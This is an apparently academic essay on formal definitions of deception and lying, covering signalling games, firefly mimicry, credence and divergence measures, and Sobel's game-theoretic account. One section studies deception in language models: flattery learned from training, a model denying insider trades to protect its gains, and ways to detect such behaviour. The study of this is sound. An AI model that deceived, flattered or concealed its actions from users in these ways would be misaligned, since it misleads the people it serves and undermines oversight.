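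Skyrms used his definition to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible at equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in his example eliminate only false states, so the example involves no deception.

### Benefit to the sender and cost to the receiver

Skyrms judges whether a sender benefits by comparing her payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis give a second game, with only terrestrial and amphibious females, to show why this is the wrong comparison. An amphibious female sends a signal that raises the male's probability that she is terrestrial from 1/2 to 2/3. She gets 4, rather than the 0 she would get if he knew her type, so she benefits by Skyrms's test. But she could have got 12 by sending an uninformative signal. Selection will make the misleading signal rarer, so she may have sent it just by mistake.

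The comparison can also miss deception. In a third game, females of all three types would do best if males could identify them, but they have only two signals. An amphibious female gets 2 if she sends the aquatic females' signal and 5 if she sends the terrestrial females' signal, so selection favours the terrestrial signal. When amphibious females send it two times in seven, a male who receives it has the same misleading probabilities as before, (7/9, 2/9, 0). Fallis and Lewis count this as deception, although the female gets less than the 10 she would get if the male knew her type.

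They look for some mechanism that keeps the misleading signal in use, such as an equilibrium or selection that makes the signal more common, rather than replacing Skyrms's comparison with a single formula. They admit that this does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for deception.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver be made worse off, which some other accounts treat as the essence of deception. White lies told to spare others embarrassment still deceive. The receiver's loss also doesn't help explain why anyone sends the signal. Skyrms himself thought that including the requirement made little difference.

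Two other philosophers revised Skyrms's account by dropping the requirement that a deceptive signal mislead. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2011) counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signalling system were it more common. This fits the boy who cried wolf, but not Signaling System 1.2, where amphibious females could send signal 1 every time and males would still go to the beach. Gregory McWhirter (2016) looks for individuals who use a signal differently from the rest of the population, as when someone says "I love you" without meaning it in a society where most people mean it. But if every female follows System 1.2, nobody departs from normal use, even though some of the signals mislead.

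### When the prey adapts

The firefly seems to be the clearest case of deception without a mind, but Zack Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* shows why it is also a difficult one. The essay invents two species, the prey *P. rey* and the predator *P. redator*. A *P. rey* firefly is exploring a new part of the forest, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates give the mating flash, so the explorer can be certain that a flash comes from a mate. Then a mutant predator starts to copy it. When the predator flashes, the explorer's probability that a predator is there falls from 1/6 to 0. This is deception because the flash misleads the explorer and gets the predator a meal.

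Over many generations, the prey adapt to a forest in which predators flash just as mates do. A flash now rules out only the possibility that nothing is there. The explorer's probabilities become 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator made the flash, his probability for the truth has doubled, and his surprisal has fallen from 1.79 nats to 1.10. The flash has made his beliefs more accurate, even though he may still fly over and be eaten.

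Fallis and Lewis reach the same result for the real fireflies and accept it. They agree that the mimic seems deceptive, and they call her sneaky, but they think she is only failing to reveal the whole truth. If they called her signal misleading, they would also have to say that the empty cup misleads the player in the shell game. Other writers, including Chisholm and Feehan, allow that someone can deceive another person merely by preventing him from becoming better informed. Fallis and Lewis regard this as keeping someone in the dark and distinguish it from deception.

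Davis compares their position with that of an executive in the book *Moral Mazes*, who asks, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" He cares less about which English word applies to the adapted case than about an asymmetry that the probabilities leave out. Mates and explorers both gain from a reliable signal, while predators exploit the signal that this common interest created.

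Davis describes the asymmetry using a distinction from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett. A signal's *informational content* is how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Its *propositional content* is what it means in the part of the game where sender and receiver have a common interest. There, the flash means that a mate is present, so a predator's flash is false even after the prey have adjusted to it.

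Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers their own account of propositional content, on which the mimic does mislead and deceive the receiver. *Deception as mimicry* goes further and argues that deception in general, including human deception, is a form of mimicry. Appealing to content gives the intuitive answer about fireflies but loses some of the simplicity of the truth-based view, because comparing the receiver's accuracy before and after a signal is no longer enough to tell whether the signal is deceptive.

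A reader's comment on Davis's essay offers another response that keeps the focus on accuracy, pointing out that the prey becomes more accurate about predators but less accurate about mates. The flash raises his probability that a mate is present from 1/3 to 2/3, which draws him to the predator. If we consider only whether a mate is present, the flash misleads him even at equilibrium.

In another case, a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses he might ask want to help him, and the rest want to send him in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says it is in the south. The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but his probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so he goes the wrong way.

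Under a truth-based definition, whether the witness has misled the seeker depends on which rule we use to measure inaccuracy. The seeker's inaccuracy fell from 1.39 nats to 1.10 by surprisal, but rose from 0.75 to 0.89 by the Brier rule. Fallis and Lewis could stay neutral between these rules because their examples had the same result under both.

### What the listener would believe if well informed

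The inventor of a game can stipulate the true state, but in a public dispute someone must decide what is true before applying a truth-based definition of deception. Tarsney tries to avoid this problem in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) by comparing the listener's beliefs with those she would endorse in better circumstances.

He writes about text produced by AI systems. People disagree about whether such systems have intentions, which raises much the same problem as fireflies do. Others have borrowed directly from biology. For example, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition on signalling theory from studies of animals.

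For Tarsney, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it. They are only "semi-ideal" because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could come close to creating them and find out what people think under them. He suggests KL divergence as one way to measure the distance between the listener's beliefs and those she would endorse.

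Suppose a voter's credence in some claim is 0.5 and would be 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her credence to 0.4 is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.95, because both leave her further from 0.7 than she began.

Tarsney doesn't measure deception against the truth, mainly because that standard could permit paternalism. He doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs people should end up with. For example, an AI system might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people accept the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. If they do, the system has moved them closer to the truth on that question. By Tarsney's standard, it has still deceived anyone who would have remained doubtful after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over.

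The restriction to public information causes a problem in the house sale if Alice's roofer told only her about the leak. If Bob read every public record about the house, his credence in a leak might still be 0.5. When Alice honestly tells him what the roofer said, his credence rises to 0.9, further from 0.5 than before. Taken literally, the definition counts her honest disclosure as deceptive. Tarsney could reply that a well-informed Bob would *endorse* trusting an honest seller, since endorsing a belief for someone in his actual position differs slightly from holding it oneself. The problem is smaller for AI-generated text that draws on public sources, but it still arises whenever a system reports something that only it has observed.

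Tarsney's standard is also laborious to apply. A direct test would compare people's beliefs before they read a system's output, after they read it, and after they had investigated the question for themselves. He estimates that testing a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

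### Speakers who are wrong about the facts

Cases where the speaker is mistaken are the best test of whether to measure deception from the truth or from the speaker's credences. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) describes a case in which Mary's phone shows the wrong date. It is Monday, but she tells her friend John that they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He mocks her for not knowing what day it is, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

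Mary's statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because it moved John away from what he would believe if he had the right information, though most people would say she made a mistake. Thormann describes a similar case in which a language model has learned from internet forums that Unicode contains a seahorse emoji, tells a user so, and cites one of the posts as evidence. If the emoji doesn't exist, the model's answer also meets Tarsney's definition, although it matches the model's own representation of the facts.

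Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive *statements*, not deception in general. Tarsney wanted to protect people from the effects of AI-generated text, and in his view a system that can talk people into harmful choices is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Counting sincere errors as deceptive makes sense for that purpose, but less sense for deciding whether Mary wronged John.

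Requiring that the sender benefit helps with Mary's case. She does benefit, because John stops laughing at her, but this needn't be why she said it was Tuesday, since she believed her phone.

The requirement is less helpful when honest mistakes are regularly profitable. Some estate agents in a town, for example, might never inspect the roofs of the houses they sell, but sincerely tell buyers that the roofs are sound. Their assurances mislead buyers, and persist because these agents sell more houses than careful ones do, so they stay in business and others copy them. This looks like deception by the standard that Fallis and Lewis apply to animals, but not by the expected-divergence criterion, because each agent expects to bring buyers' beliefs closer to her own. The second verdict seems fairer to an individual agent, even if buyers have good reason to distrust the trade as a whole.

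A would-be deceiver can be wrong about the facts too. If Alice lies to Bob that the roof is sound, and it happens to be sound, his surprisal on learning the truth falls from 0.69 nats to 0.11. On the truth-based view, she hasn't deceived him, because she moved him closer to the truth. A defender of this view could reply that she tried to deceive him and failed, but identifying the attempt requires knowing what Alice believed about the roof, which Bob's change of credence doesn't reveal.

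The disagreement shrinks when we consider many statements instead of one. Skyrms does this by requiring that senders mislead "systematically", and Tarsney by asking what a statement "tends" to do. Suppose that Alice sells a hundred houses and is 0.9 confident each time that the roof leaks, and that ninety of the roofs do leak. If she tells every buyer that the roof is sound and they all react as Bob did, their surprisal rises by 1.61 nats in ninety cases and falls by 0.59 in the other ten. The average rise is 1.39 nats, which equals the increase in divergence that Alice expected from each lie.

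The match depends on her being right as often as she expects. Suppose the careless agents are each 0.9 confident that a roof is sound, but 70 percent of the roofs leak. They expect their assurances to lower a buyer's surprisal by 0.37 nats, but it rises by 0.95 nats on average. Nobody could discover this from the agents' credences alone.

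## Deception and lying as matters of sincerity and intention

An estate agent who sincerely tells a buyer that an uninspected roof is sound may be careless, but few people would call her a liar, because she believes what she says. Most philosophers of lying hold that whether a person lies depends on how her words relate to her own beliefs, and that whether she deceives depends partly on what she is trying to do. On this view, her expectations about the listener's credences matter only as evidence of her aim.

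Logicians have expressed this view in formulas. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews several of these formulas against conditions drawn from philosophy. Most of the conditions match the traditional definitions of lying and deceiving, but deceiving also requires that the deceiver supply the misleading evidence. If a customer thinks an estate agent is an expert only because a friend told him so, the agent hasn't deceived him by dressing like one.

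The first definition of lying in the review to meet every condition comes from Sakama and colleagues (2010):

C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p

In words, speaker i tells listener j that p, i believes that p is false, and i intends j to believe p. The listener's beliefs appear only as something the speaker intends, so what the listener believed beforehand makes no difference. The expected-divergence criterion, by contrast, depends on those prior beliefs and has no term for intention.

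### Lying with partial beliefs

The formula treats belief as all or nothing, so it doesn't count speakers as lying if they are only fairly sure that their words are false. Marsili gives the example of Kermit, whose credence that there are chocolate cookies in the jar is 0.25. If he tells Elmo that there are, he is lying, although he doesn't fully believe that the jar has none. Marsili's weaker *comparative insincerity condition* covers Kermit because it requires only that the speaker give her assertion a probability below 0.5.

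Someone who asserts a claim without believing it either true or false isn't lying. Heidenreich's review classifies such assertions separately as *bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for them.

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, argues that any account of lying in terms of credences should preserve a ranking. Asserting something you think very likely false is worse than asserting something you regard as a coin toss, which is worse than asserting something you are confident is true. This ranking doesn't mention the listener, whereas Krauss requires the speaker to expect that the listener will end up less accurate if he trusts her. Benton offers three cases in which this requirement seems to give the wrong result. The table adapts them to the house sale and specifies how far Bob's credence shifts, which Benton leaves open.

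| What Alice says | Her credence in a leak | Bob's credence in a leak | KL before | KL after | A lie by Marsili's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The roof is sound" | 1 | 0 → 0 | infinite | infinite | yes |
| "The roof is sound" | 1 | 0.1 → 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.53 | yes |
| "The roof leaks" | 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.97 | 0 | 0.23 | no |

In the first row, Alice is certain that the roof leaks and says the opposite, so she is plainly lying. But Bob is already certain that the roof is sound, so she can't expect to make him any less accurate. The divergence is infinite both before and after she speaks, so the change in it is undefined. Under the Brier rule, his inaccuracy stays at its maximum of 1. Krauss could object that Bob doesn't count as trusting Alice if her words don't raise his credence. Benton answers that to trust someone is to be ready to believe whatever she is about to say. It would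 be odd if Bob stopped trusting Alice just because she told him something he was already sure of.

If Bob has a little doubt, as in the second row, Alice can expect to do some damage, and Krauss's requirement counts her statement as a lie. Benton objects that Alice has the same conviction and says the same words in both cases, so either both statements are lies or neither is.

In the third row, Alice and Bob agree, and she tells him what she thinks. He becomes much surer than she is, and the divergence rises by 0.23 nats, about as much as in the second row. Krauss offers only necessary conditions for lying, so he doesn't have to call this a lie. But if expected damage makes liars blameworthy, Alice is as much to blame here as she is for the lie in the second row. Benton adds that requiring an intention to deceive wouldn't help if that intention amounts to expecting the listener to trust the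 speaker and lose accuracy. He notes that Marsili's condition classifies all three cases correctly.

### What Benton's cases show about deception

Someone who accepts the expected-divergence criterion can grant that Marsili's condition is the better test of lying, because the criterion defines deception, not lying. If Bob is certain that the roof is sound, Alice can lie to him about it without changing his view. This answers much, but not all, of Benton's argument.

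The case in which Bob is completely certain still poses some difficulty. Marsili points out that on most standard accounts of deception, a speaker attempts to deceive even when the listener already holds the false belief, because her testimony helps to sustain it. A listener who updates by conditionalization can never move from a credence of exactly 0, so he doesn't need this support. Real people do need it. Next week Bob might notice a damp patch, and remembering what Alice told him might help to sustain his false belief. To count her lie as deceptive, one would have to compare Bob's beliefs with what they would have been without the lie, rather than with what they were before she spoke.

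One could also doubt that anyone is completely certain about a roof. Suppose Bob thinks Alice's reports are right with probability 0.9, so that her denial divides his odds of a leak by nine. If his credence in a leak starts at 0.1, the lie raises his surprisal on learning the truth by 2.10 nats. If it starts at 0.01, the rise is 2.19, and it approaches 2.20 as he nears certainty that there is no leak. Under the logarithmic rule, these lies are therefore about equally deceptive, except at a credence of exactly 0, where the comparison breaks down. Under the Brier score, the lie raises his penalty by 0.17 if his credence starts at 0.1 but by only 0.018 if it starts at 0.01, and the rise approaches 0 as he nears certainty.

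The truthful Alice is a harder case, because the criterion counts her statement as deceptive. Part of the answer is how Bob became overconfident. If he and Alice each started from even odds and reached 0.8 on separate evidence, Alice should be about 0.94 confident, since she knows his credence and can combine it with her own. Bob would then be right to rise to 0.94 when he hears from her, and the divergence would be zero. The case makes most sense if they both read the same roofer's letter and Bob, not knowing this, counts it twice. Alice can foresee his mistake and could prevent it by mentioning the letter.

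If she doesn't mention the letter, she lets him overestimate the evidence, which is at least arguably deceptive. But if she spoke only because he asked what she thought, most people would be reluctant to call her deceptive. Someone who thinks deception requires intention can simply explain that she wasn't trying to mislead him.

### Two kinds of blame

Marsili also rejects Krauss's approach to defining lying. Most philosophers who define lying want a *descriptively accurate* definition, one that covers all and only the statements people ordinarily call lies. Krauss mainly wants a definition that captures what is wrong with lying. Marsili argues that nobody can provide one without first getting the ordinary cases right. If all lies are wrong in the same distinctive way, and Alice's lie to a completely certain Bob isn't expected to do any damage, then expected damage can't be what makes lies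 distinctively wrong. The same reasoning applies to any definition that leaves out some lies.

Marsili considers the reply that a philosopher could deliberately replace the ordinary concept with a neater one that might be useful in ethics or law. He thinks this is coherent and possibly worth doing, but says it is a different project from the one Krauss joined. A defender of the expected-divergence criterion could say she is doing something similar for deception. She would then have to accept that her use of the word will sometimes surprise people, as it may in the case of the roofer's letter.

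Krauss's counterexample to Marsili was a speaker with credence 0.51 who makes a flat assertion to a listener with credence 0.5. Marsili gives the case little weight because he doesn't think anyone has clear intuitions about whether this is a lie. His condition predicts this, since intuitions should be weakest when the speaker's credence is near 0.5 and become firmer as it approaches certainty. This is a fair reply, though the evidence on both sides consists of philosophers' judgments about invented cases.

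According to Marsili, a liar is to blame because she breaks a norm of sincerity, and the surer she is that her assertion is false, the more seriously she breaks it. This view puts him in the tradition of Augustine and Kant, but unlike them, he doesn't think lying is always forbidden. In his view, insincerity counts against a statement, but other considerations can outweigh it.

He ends with a partial reconciliation, in which insincerity defines lying and makes every lie wrong to some degree. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and the more damage a speaker expects such an attempt to do, the more she is to blame for it. Alice's lie to a Bob who is certain that the roof is sound gets the highest possible score for insincerity but zero for expected damage. Her true remark about the surveyor's visit scores zero for insincerity but 0.78 nats for damage. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer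 (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, separate insincerity and damage in a similar way. They use computer simulations to study how the damage to a listener depends on how severe the lies are and how much he trusts the liar.

This division of labour suits the expected-divergence criterion, which was never a good test of sincerity. But it also narrows the criterion's role, because the criterion can't explain everything wrong with Alice's lie.

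### Lies that deceive nobody

Assertions also vary in strength, as Marsili had already discussed in *Lying and Certainty*. "I think the roof is sound" commits Alice to less than "I swear the roof is sound". In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung proposes that the degree of a lie is the strength of the assertion minus the speaker's credence. If "I think" has strength 0.6, "I swear" has strength 1 and Alice's credence that the roof is sound is 0.1, the hedged lie scores 0.5 and the sworn one 0.9.

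These strengths are invented, and using the formula would require a way to measure assertions and credences on the same scale. Jung also observes that people almost never have a credence of 1. If a flat assertion has a strength close to 1, the formula therefore counts nearly every honest assertion as a slight lie. Alice would be lying slightly if she were 0.8 confident that the roof leaks and said that it does. A threshold could exclude such cases, but Jung would have to justify it, just as Krauss asked defenders of the belief requirement to justify theirs.

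Jung defends his account against Krauss's by appealing to bald-faced lies. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see water dripping through the ceiling, and Alice tells him that the roof is sound. Bob is no worse informed, so Jung concludes that Krauss has to deny that she lied. This isn't quite fair to Krauss, whose requirement assumes that the listener trusts the speaker. Jung's point does hold for the expected-divergence criterion, but that seems to be the right result, since Alice lied to Bob without deceiving him about anything.

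A liar can even intend her listener to learn the truth. Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, describes a case in which Pinocchio tells the police something false so that they will see his nose grow and work out what really happened. Unlike Bob under the dripping ceiling, the police didn't already know the truth. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that liars must intend to be deceptive, though perhaps only by concealing information. She could reply that Pinocchio's statement is still deceptive even though his nose reveals the truth. Krstić answers that Pinocchio didn't intend the statement to be deceptive, since he meant it to work together with his nose.

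If the police start with a credence of 0.5 and become certain of the truth, the divergence of their credences from Pinocchio's falls from 0.69 nats to zero. His statement is a lie by Marsili's condition but the opposite of deceptive by the expected-divergence criterion. A test based on his intention gives the same result as the criterion. Only a test of sincerity gives a different result, because it concerns lying rather than deception.

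### False statements that help

Pinocchio's lie works only because the police see through it, but people can also learn from a falsehood that they believe. In a case that a referee put to Krauss, the speaker kindly denies a proposition to lower an overconfident listener's credence towards her own, which is 0.6. She gives her assertion a probability of only 0.4, so she has lied by Marsili's condition. But she hasn't deceived him about the proposition, judging by either her intention or the divergence, which drops to 0.005 nats even if his credence falls only to 0.65.

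A comment on the online essay *Formalizing Deception* gives a stranger example. A woman wrongly believes that an invisible dragon lives in her garage. A friend tells her, falsely, that no dragon can stand the smell of motor oil. She believes him, remembers that her car has leaked a large puddle of oil onto the garage floor, and concludes that there is no dragon.

The commenter meant the example as an objection to the essay's own definition of deception, but it works equally well against any definition that considers only whether the listener ends up better informed. The woman might reasonably want her friend never to lie to her, even when a lie would improve her beliefs, or she might be happy with helpful lies. Neither preference is about how accurate her beliefs are, so a measure of accuracy can't represent it. Someone who holds the divergence view can say that the friend deceived her about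 what dragons can stand and undeceived her about the garage. But if she objects to his lying as such, her complaint is that he broke a norm of sincerity, which has to come from outside the divergence view.

The hardest examples involve two speakers who say the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a physics teacher tells her class that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle. She knows the orbit is slightly elliptical, but a circle is a useful first approximation that she plans to refine later. Another teacher, who coaches a rival quiz team, says the same thing to a similar class because she hopes they will get a question about the orbit wrong. The two classes change their beliefs in the same way, yet most people would call only the coach deceptive.

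If each class's probability for a slight ellipse falls from 1/3 to 0.1, its surprisal on learning the truth rises from 1.10 nats to 2.30. By the expected-divergence criterion, both teachers were deceptive about the shape of the orbit. Neither was deceptive about roughly where the Earth will be in March, because both classes moved closer to what their teachers think. Whichever question is used, the criterion gives the same verdict on both teachers.

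A defender of the criterion could say that both teachers deceived their classes about the shape of the orbit, but only one had a good reason. People already accept this about white lies. The defender could also point out that the coach's class is wrong about why she is telling them this. This distinguishes the classes, but it depends on a further belief about the teacher, which the students may not have. A third option is to assess each class at the end of the course, when the first teacher expects to have corrected the approximation, but this judges a course of lessons instead of a single statement.

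Another commenter on *Formalizing Deception* suggests that "deceptive" can describe either information that leads someone to a false belief or an action meant to give someone such information, and doubts that any single formal definition could cover both. The expected-divergence criterion falls between these two meanings because it requires the speaker to foresee that the listener will be misled, which rules out honest mistakes, but not to want it. When a speaker foresees this but is indifferent to it or regrets it, people seem to decide whether to call her deceptive more by what she wanted than by what she foresaw.

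### Intention without a mind

If intention matters this much, the dispute over whether AI systems have intentions makes it harder to say whether they can deceive. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) aims to require as little as possible. On his account, a system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs in others, or keep them from acquiring true ones, because this helps it achieve its goals. He counts a system as having a goal whenever describing it as having that goal helps to explain or predict what it does. Goals thus take the place of intention in the traditional definition, much as benefit to the sender does in biology.

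Dung then describes five dimensions on which systems that meet this minimal condition can differ: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness (whether the system has explicit internal representations) and awareness of its situation. An opossum that plays dead and a chatbot that plans a fraud could both be deceivers, with very different profiles.

Thormann (2026) thinks this puts too much into one category. An opossum that plays dead whenever it is frightened isn't trying to make a predator believe anything in particular, and a chatbot may flatter users only because training rewarded agreement. Thormann wants a definition of *strategic* deception that excludes honest errors and reflexes like these, but doesn't require a human mind.

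For this he uses *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, generalized versions of beliefs and desires defined by what they do. Together they produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires, provided that what it g-believes is true. Each state must be able to change while the other stays the same, and changing it must change the behaviour. A thermostat just about qualifies, because its reading and its target temperature can vary separately and both affect whether the heating comes on. A table doesn't, because it can't behave differently. The states must also exist *because* they have this effect, through design, training or selection.

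On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone about p if it meets the following conditions:

- Its behaviour causes him to g-believe p, which is false, or prevents him from g-believing that p is false.
- The system g-believes that p is false.
- Its behaviour results from a g-desire that he g-believe p (or not g-believe the opposite), together with a g-belief that the behaviour will make him g-believe p.

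A thermostat can't meet these conditions, because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else believes. The system's view of p and its prediction about the listener closely resemble Alice's credences and her model of Bob. But the definition doesn't involve degrees, and it requires a desire, which the expected-divergence criterion does not. If both physics teachers g-believe that the class will come to accept a perfect circle, only the coach has to g-desire it.

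Thormann's other argument is that skilled deception can look exactly like honesty. A capable deceiver adapts to what the listener already believes and can check, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. He therefore thinks researchers should look for the internal states that drive a system's behaviour. This argument is more about detecting deception than defining it. A system that causes false beliefs for the sake of its goals satisfies Dung's condition however honest it looks, although an observer may never find out. Dung accepts that if a system has beliefs, they matter more to deception than whether its behaviour serves its goals.

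It is uncertain whether current language models have the states Thormann describes. He cites evidence that their internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones, and that it can represent what a character in a story believes. Nobody has yet shown that a model uses a prediction about its listener's beliefs to choose a misleading answer. Thormann suggests checking whether a model represents the listener acquiring a false belief while it gives a deceptive answer, then interfering with that representation to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

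Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that output alone can easily suggest an intention. He imagines a program that tosses two fair coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and hide it. Although this looks like a plan to deceive, the program didn't choose the words for their effect on anyone's beliefs. The expected-divergence criterion doesn't apply either, because the program has no model of the user.

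Language models also choose words partly at random, by sampling from the probabilities they assign to possible next words, so a model could assign a high probability to admitting the trade and still produce a denial. Even a preference for a false answer could have some cause other than the advantage of misleading people. Shkolnikov therefore compares false denials of trades that took place with false confessions to trades that didn't. Only the denials protect the model's gains, so a preference for falsehoods mainly in those cases is evidence that the advantage of misleading the user affects the model's choice.

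In a preprint on experiments with two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism one might infer from it. In other trials, he found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. He doesn't conclude that the deception originated with the model. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive her listener, but the strategy came from the scriptwriter, and a model may likewise take its strategy from its prompt or training data.

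## Deception as damage to the listener's decisions

A buyer who trusts a misleading script may pay too much for a house, no matter who wrote it. Some definitions of deception start from losses like this. Bob uses his beliefs to decide what to do, so on this view Alice deceives him if her words lead him to make a worse choice. Skyrms moved toward this view by requiring that deception leave the receiver worse off.

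### Sobel's three definitions

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel defines lying by what the speaker says, deception by what the listener comes to believe, and damage by what the listener then does. In his version of the sender-receiver game, θ is the true state, m is the sender's message, µ(·|m) is the receiver's probability distribution over the states after hearing m, and y(m) is the action the receiver then chooses. Some messages have an accepted meaning, such as "the roof is sound", unlike the signals in Lewis's games, but players needn't use or interpret them that way.

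- A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning is that the state belongs to some set Θ₀, and θ is not in Θ₀.
- A message m is *deceptive* if the sender could have sent another message n such that µ(·|m) = wµ(·|n) + (1−w)ρ. Here w is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a distribution that gives θ no probability, and µ(·|n) gives θ some probability.
- A message m is *damaging* if the sender could have sent a message n for which U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)), where U is the receiver's payoff.

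By the formula for deception, the receiver's belief is a mixture of a belief he could have had and one that puts all its probability on false possibilities. For example, a hostile witness sends the seeker south when the object is in the north. If the witness had said "north", the seeker would have given north a probability of 2/3 and south 1/3. Instead he gives north 1/3 and south 2/3, which is an equal mixture of that belief and certainty that the object is in the south, so the witness deceived him by Sobel's definition. The logarithmic and Brier rules gave conflicting results for this case because they compared the seeker's belief with his prior, whereas Sobel compares it with the belief another message would have produced.

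None of the definitions mentions the sender's purpose. Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay to support leaving purpose out of the definition of lying. They asked people to judge eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether she meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

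Sobel's basic model assumes that the sender knows the state. If the sender and receiver start with different beliefs, Sobel applies the definitions from the sender's point of view, which the expected-divergence criterion also uses.

### Lies, deception and damage come apart

If every seller exaggerates and every buyer allows for it, buyers can end up with accurate beliefs. The exaggerations are lies but don't deceive anyone. Sobel's other example of this "puffery" is the inflated letter of recommendation. A seller can also deceive a buyer without lying, by revealing only part of what she knows.

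Deception doesn't always damage the listener's decision. Suppose a house's condition is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer wants his offer to match it. Every seller sends the same message, so he learns nothing and offers 0.5. Any other message would have convinced him that the condition was exactly 0.5. A seller whose house is at 0.5 therefore deceives him by sending the usual message, because a different one would have convinced him of the truth, but he would have offered 0.5 in either case.

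The firefly example in Davis's essay shows that damage doesn't require deception. Once the prey have adapted, a flash means a mate or a predator, and darkness means that nothing is there. A predator that stays dark gives the prey no reason to suspect a predator, so darkness can't serve as the better message n in Sobel's definition of deception, and the predator's flash is not deceptive. The flash is still damaging, because prey that saw only darkness would have stayed away and lived.

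Sobel calls a message *strongly deceptive* if some other message would have moved the receiver's belief in a straight line towards certainty of the truth. He also proves that a strongly deceptive message damages the receiver, whatever his preferences, if he chooses the best action given his beliefs and the two messages would lead him to different actions. When there are only two states, as with a roof that either leaks or doesn't, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive.

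The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, includes damage in its definition of deception. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and has a material effect on them. Sobel thinks this makes sense for an agency whose job is to prevent harm, but he keeps damage separate from deception in his own definitions.

### An observer who knows everything

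*Formalizing Deception* defines deception entirely by its effect on a decision. In its example, a police officer questions a murder suspect. She scores 1 if she convicts a guilty suspect or releases an innocent one, and −1 otherwise. The example also includes Judy, an all-knowing observer who wants what the officer wants. Judy knows whether the suspect is guilty and how everything the officer observes will affect her verdict. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would rather the officer decided with no memory of them.

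The essay concedes that this definition has some odd results. If an innocent suspect truthfully says that he was the last person seen with the victim, and this makes a conviction more likely, his honest answer is deceptive. If he invents an alibi that sounds better than the true one, and the officer believes it and lets him go, his lie isn't deceptive, because she made the right decision. And if she reaches her verdicts more or less at random, the observations that count as deceptive will be random too.

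The expected-divergence criterion handles the false alibi better, because the suspect expects the alibi to move the officer's beliefs about his whereabouts away from his own. But the criterion has the same trouble with inconvenient truths. Suppose the suspect knows he is innocent and expects his honest answer to raise the officer's credence in his guilt from 0.4 to 0.6. He expects her surprisal on learning he is innocent to rise from 0.51 to 0.92 nats. The criterion therefore also counts his answer as deceptive about his guilt, although the answer makes her better informed about who last saw the victim.

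Another oddity is that a set of observations can be deceptive when no part of it is. Suppose the officer starts with credence 0.3 that an innocent suspect is guilty, and convicts if it rises above 0.5. Two unlucky facts each triple her odds of guilt, so one raises her credence to 0.56 and both raise it to 0.79. The officer would still convict if Judy removed only one fact, but not if Judy removed both, so the pair is deceptive though neither fact is by itself. Divergence avoids this problem because each fact raises the officer's surprisal on learning that he is innocent, from 0.36 nats to 0.83 and then to 1.58.

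The paper's defence is that the officer cares more about making the right decision than about having an accurate picture of the world. The definition still accounts for accuracy when she needs it to decide well. This is a good reason for the officer to want Judy's help, but a weaker reason to call an honest suspect deceptive.

### One bet and many

A bet shows how far damage and divergence can differ. Suppose Bob can bet £1 at even odds that it will rain on Saturday, and does so whenever his credence in rain is above 0.5. Alice's credence is 0.3, so she expects the bet to lose 40 pence on average (0.3 × £1 − 0.7 × £1).

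| Bob's credence in rain | Does he bet? | His expected winnings, by Alice's lights | KL divergence from Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | no | £0 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | yes | −£0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | yes | −£0.40 | 1.50 |

If Alice persuades Bob to raise his credence from 0.45 to 0.55, he decides to bet, at an expected cost of 40 pence by her own credence, and the divergence rises by only 0.08 nats. If she then persuades him to go from 0.55 to 0.95, the divergence rises by another 1.37 nats, about seventeen times as much, but his expected loss stays the same because he had already decided to bet.

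The second push could still harm Bob. Suppose that before placing the bet he sees a forecast that halves his odds of rain. If his credence was 0.55, it falls to 0.38 and he keeps his money, but if it was 0.95, it falls only to 0.90 and he bets anyway. The push may also affect other choices that depend on the weather, such as whether to cancel a picnic.

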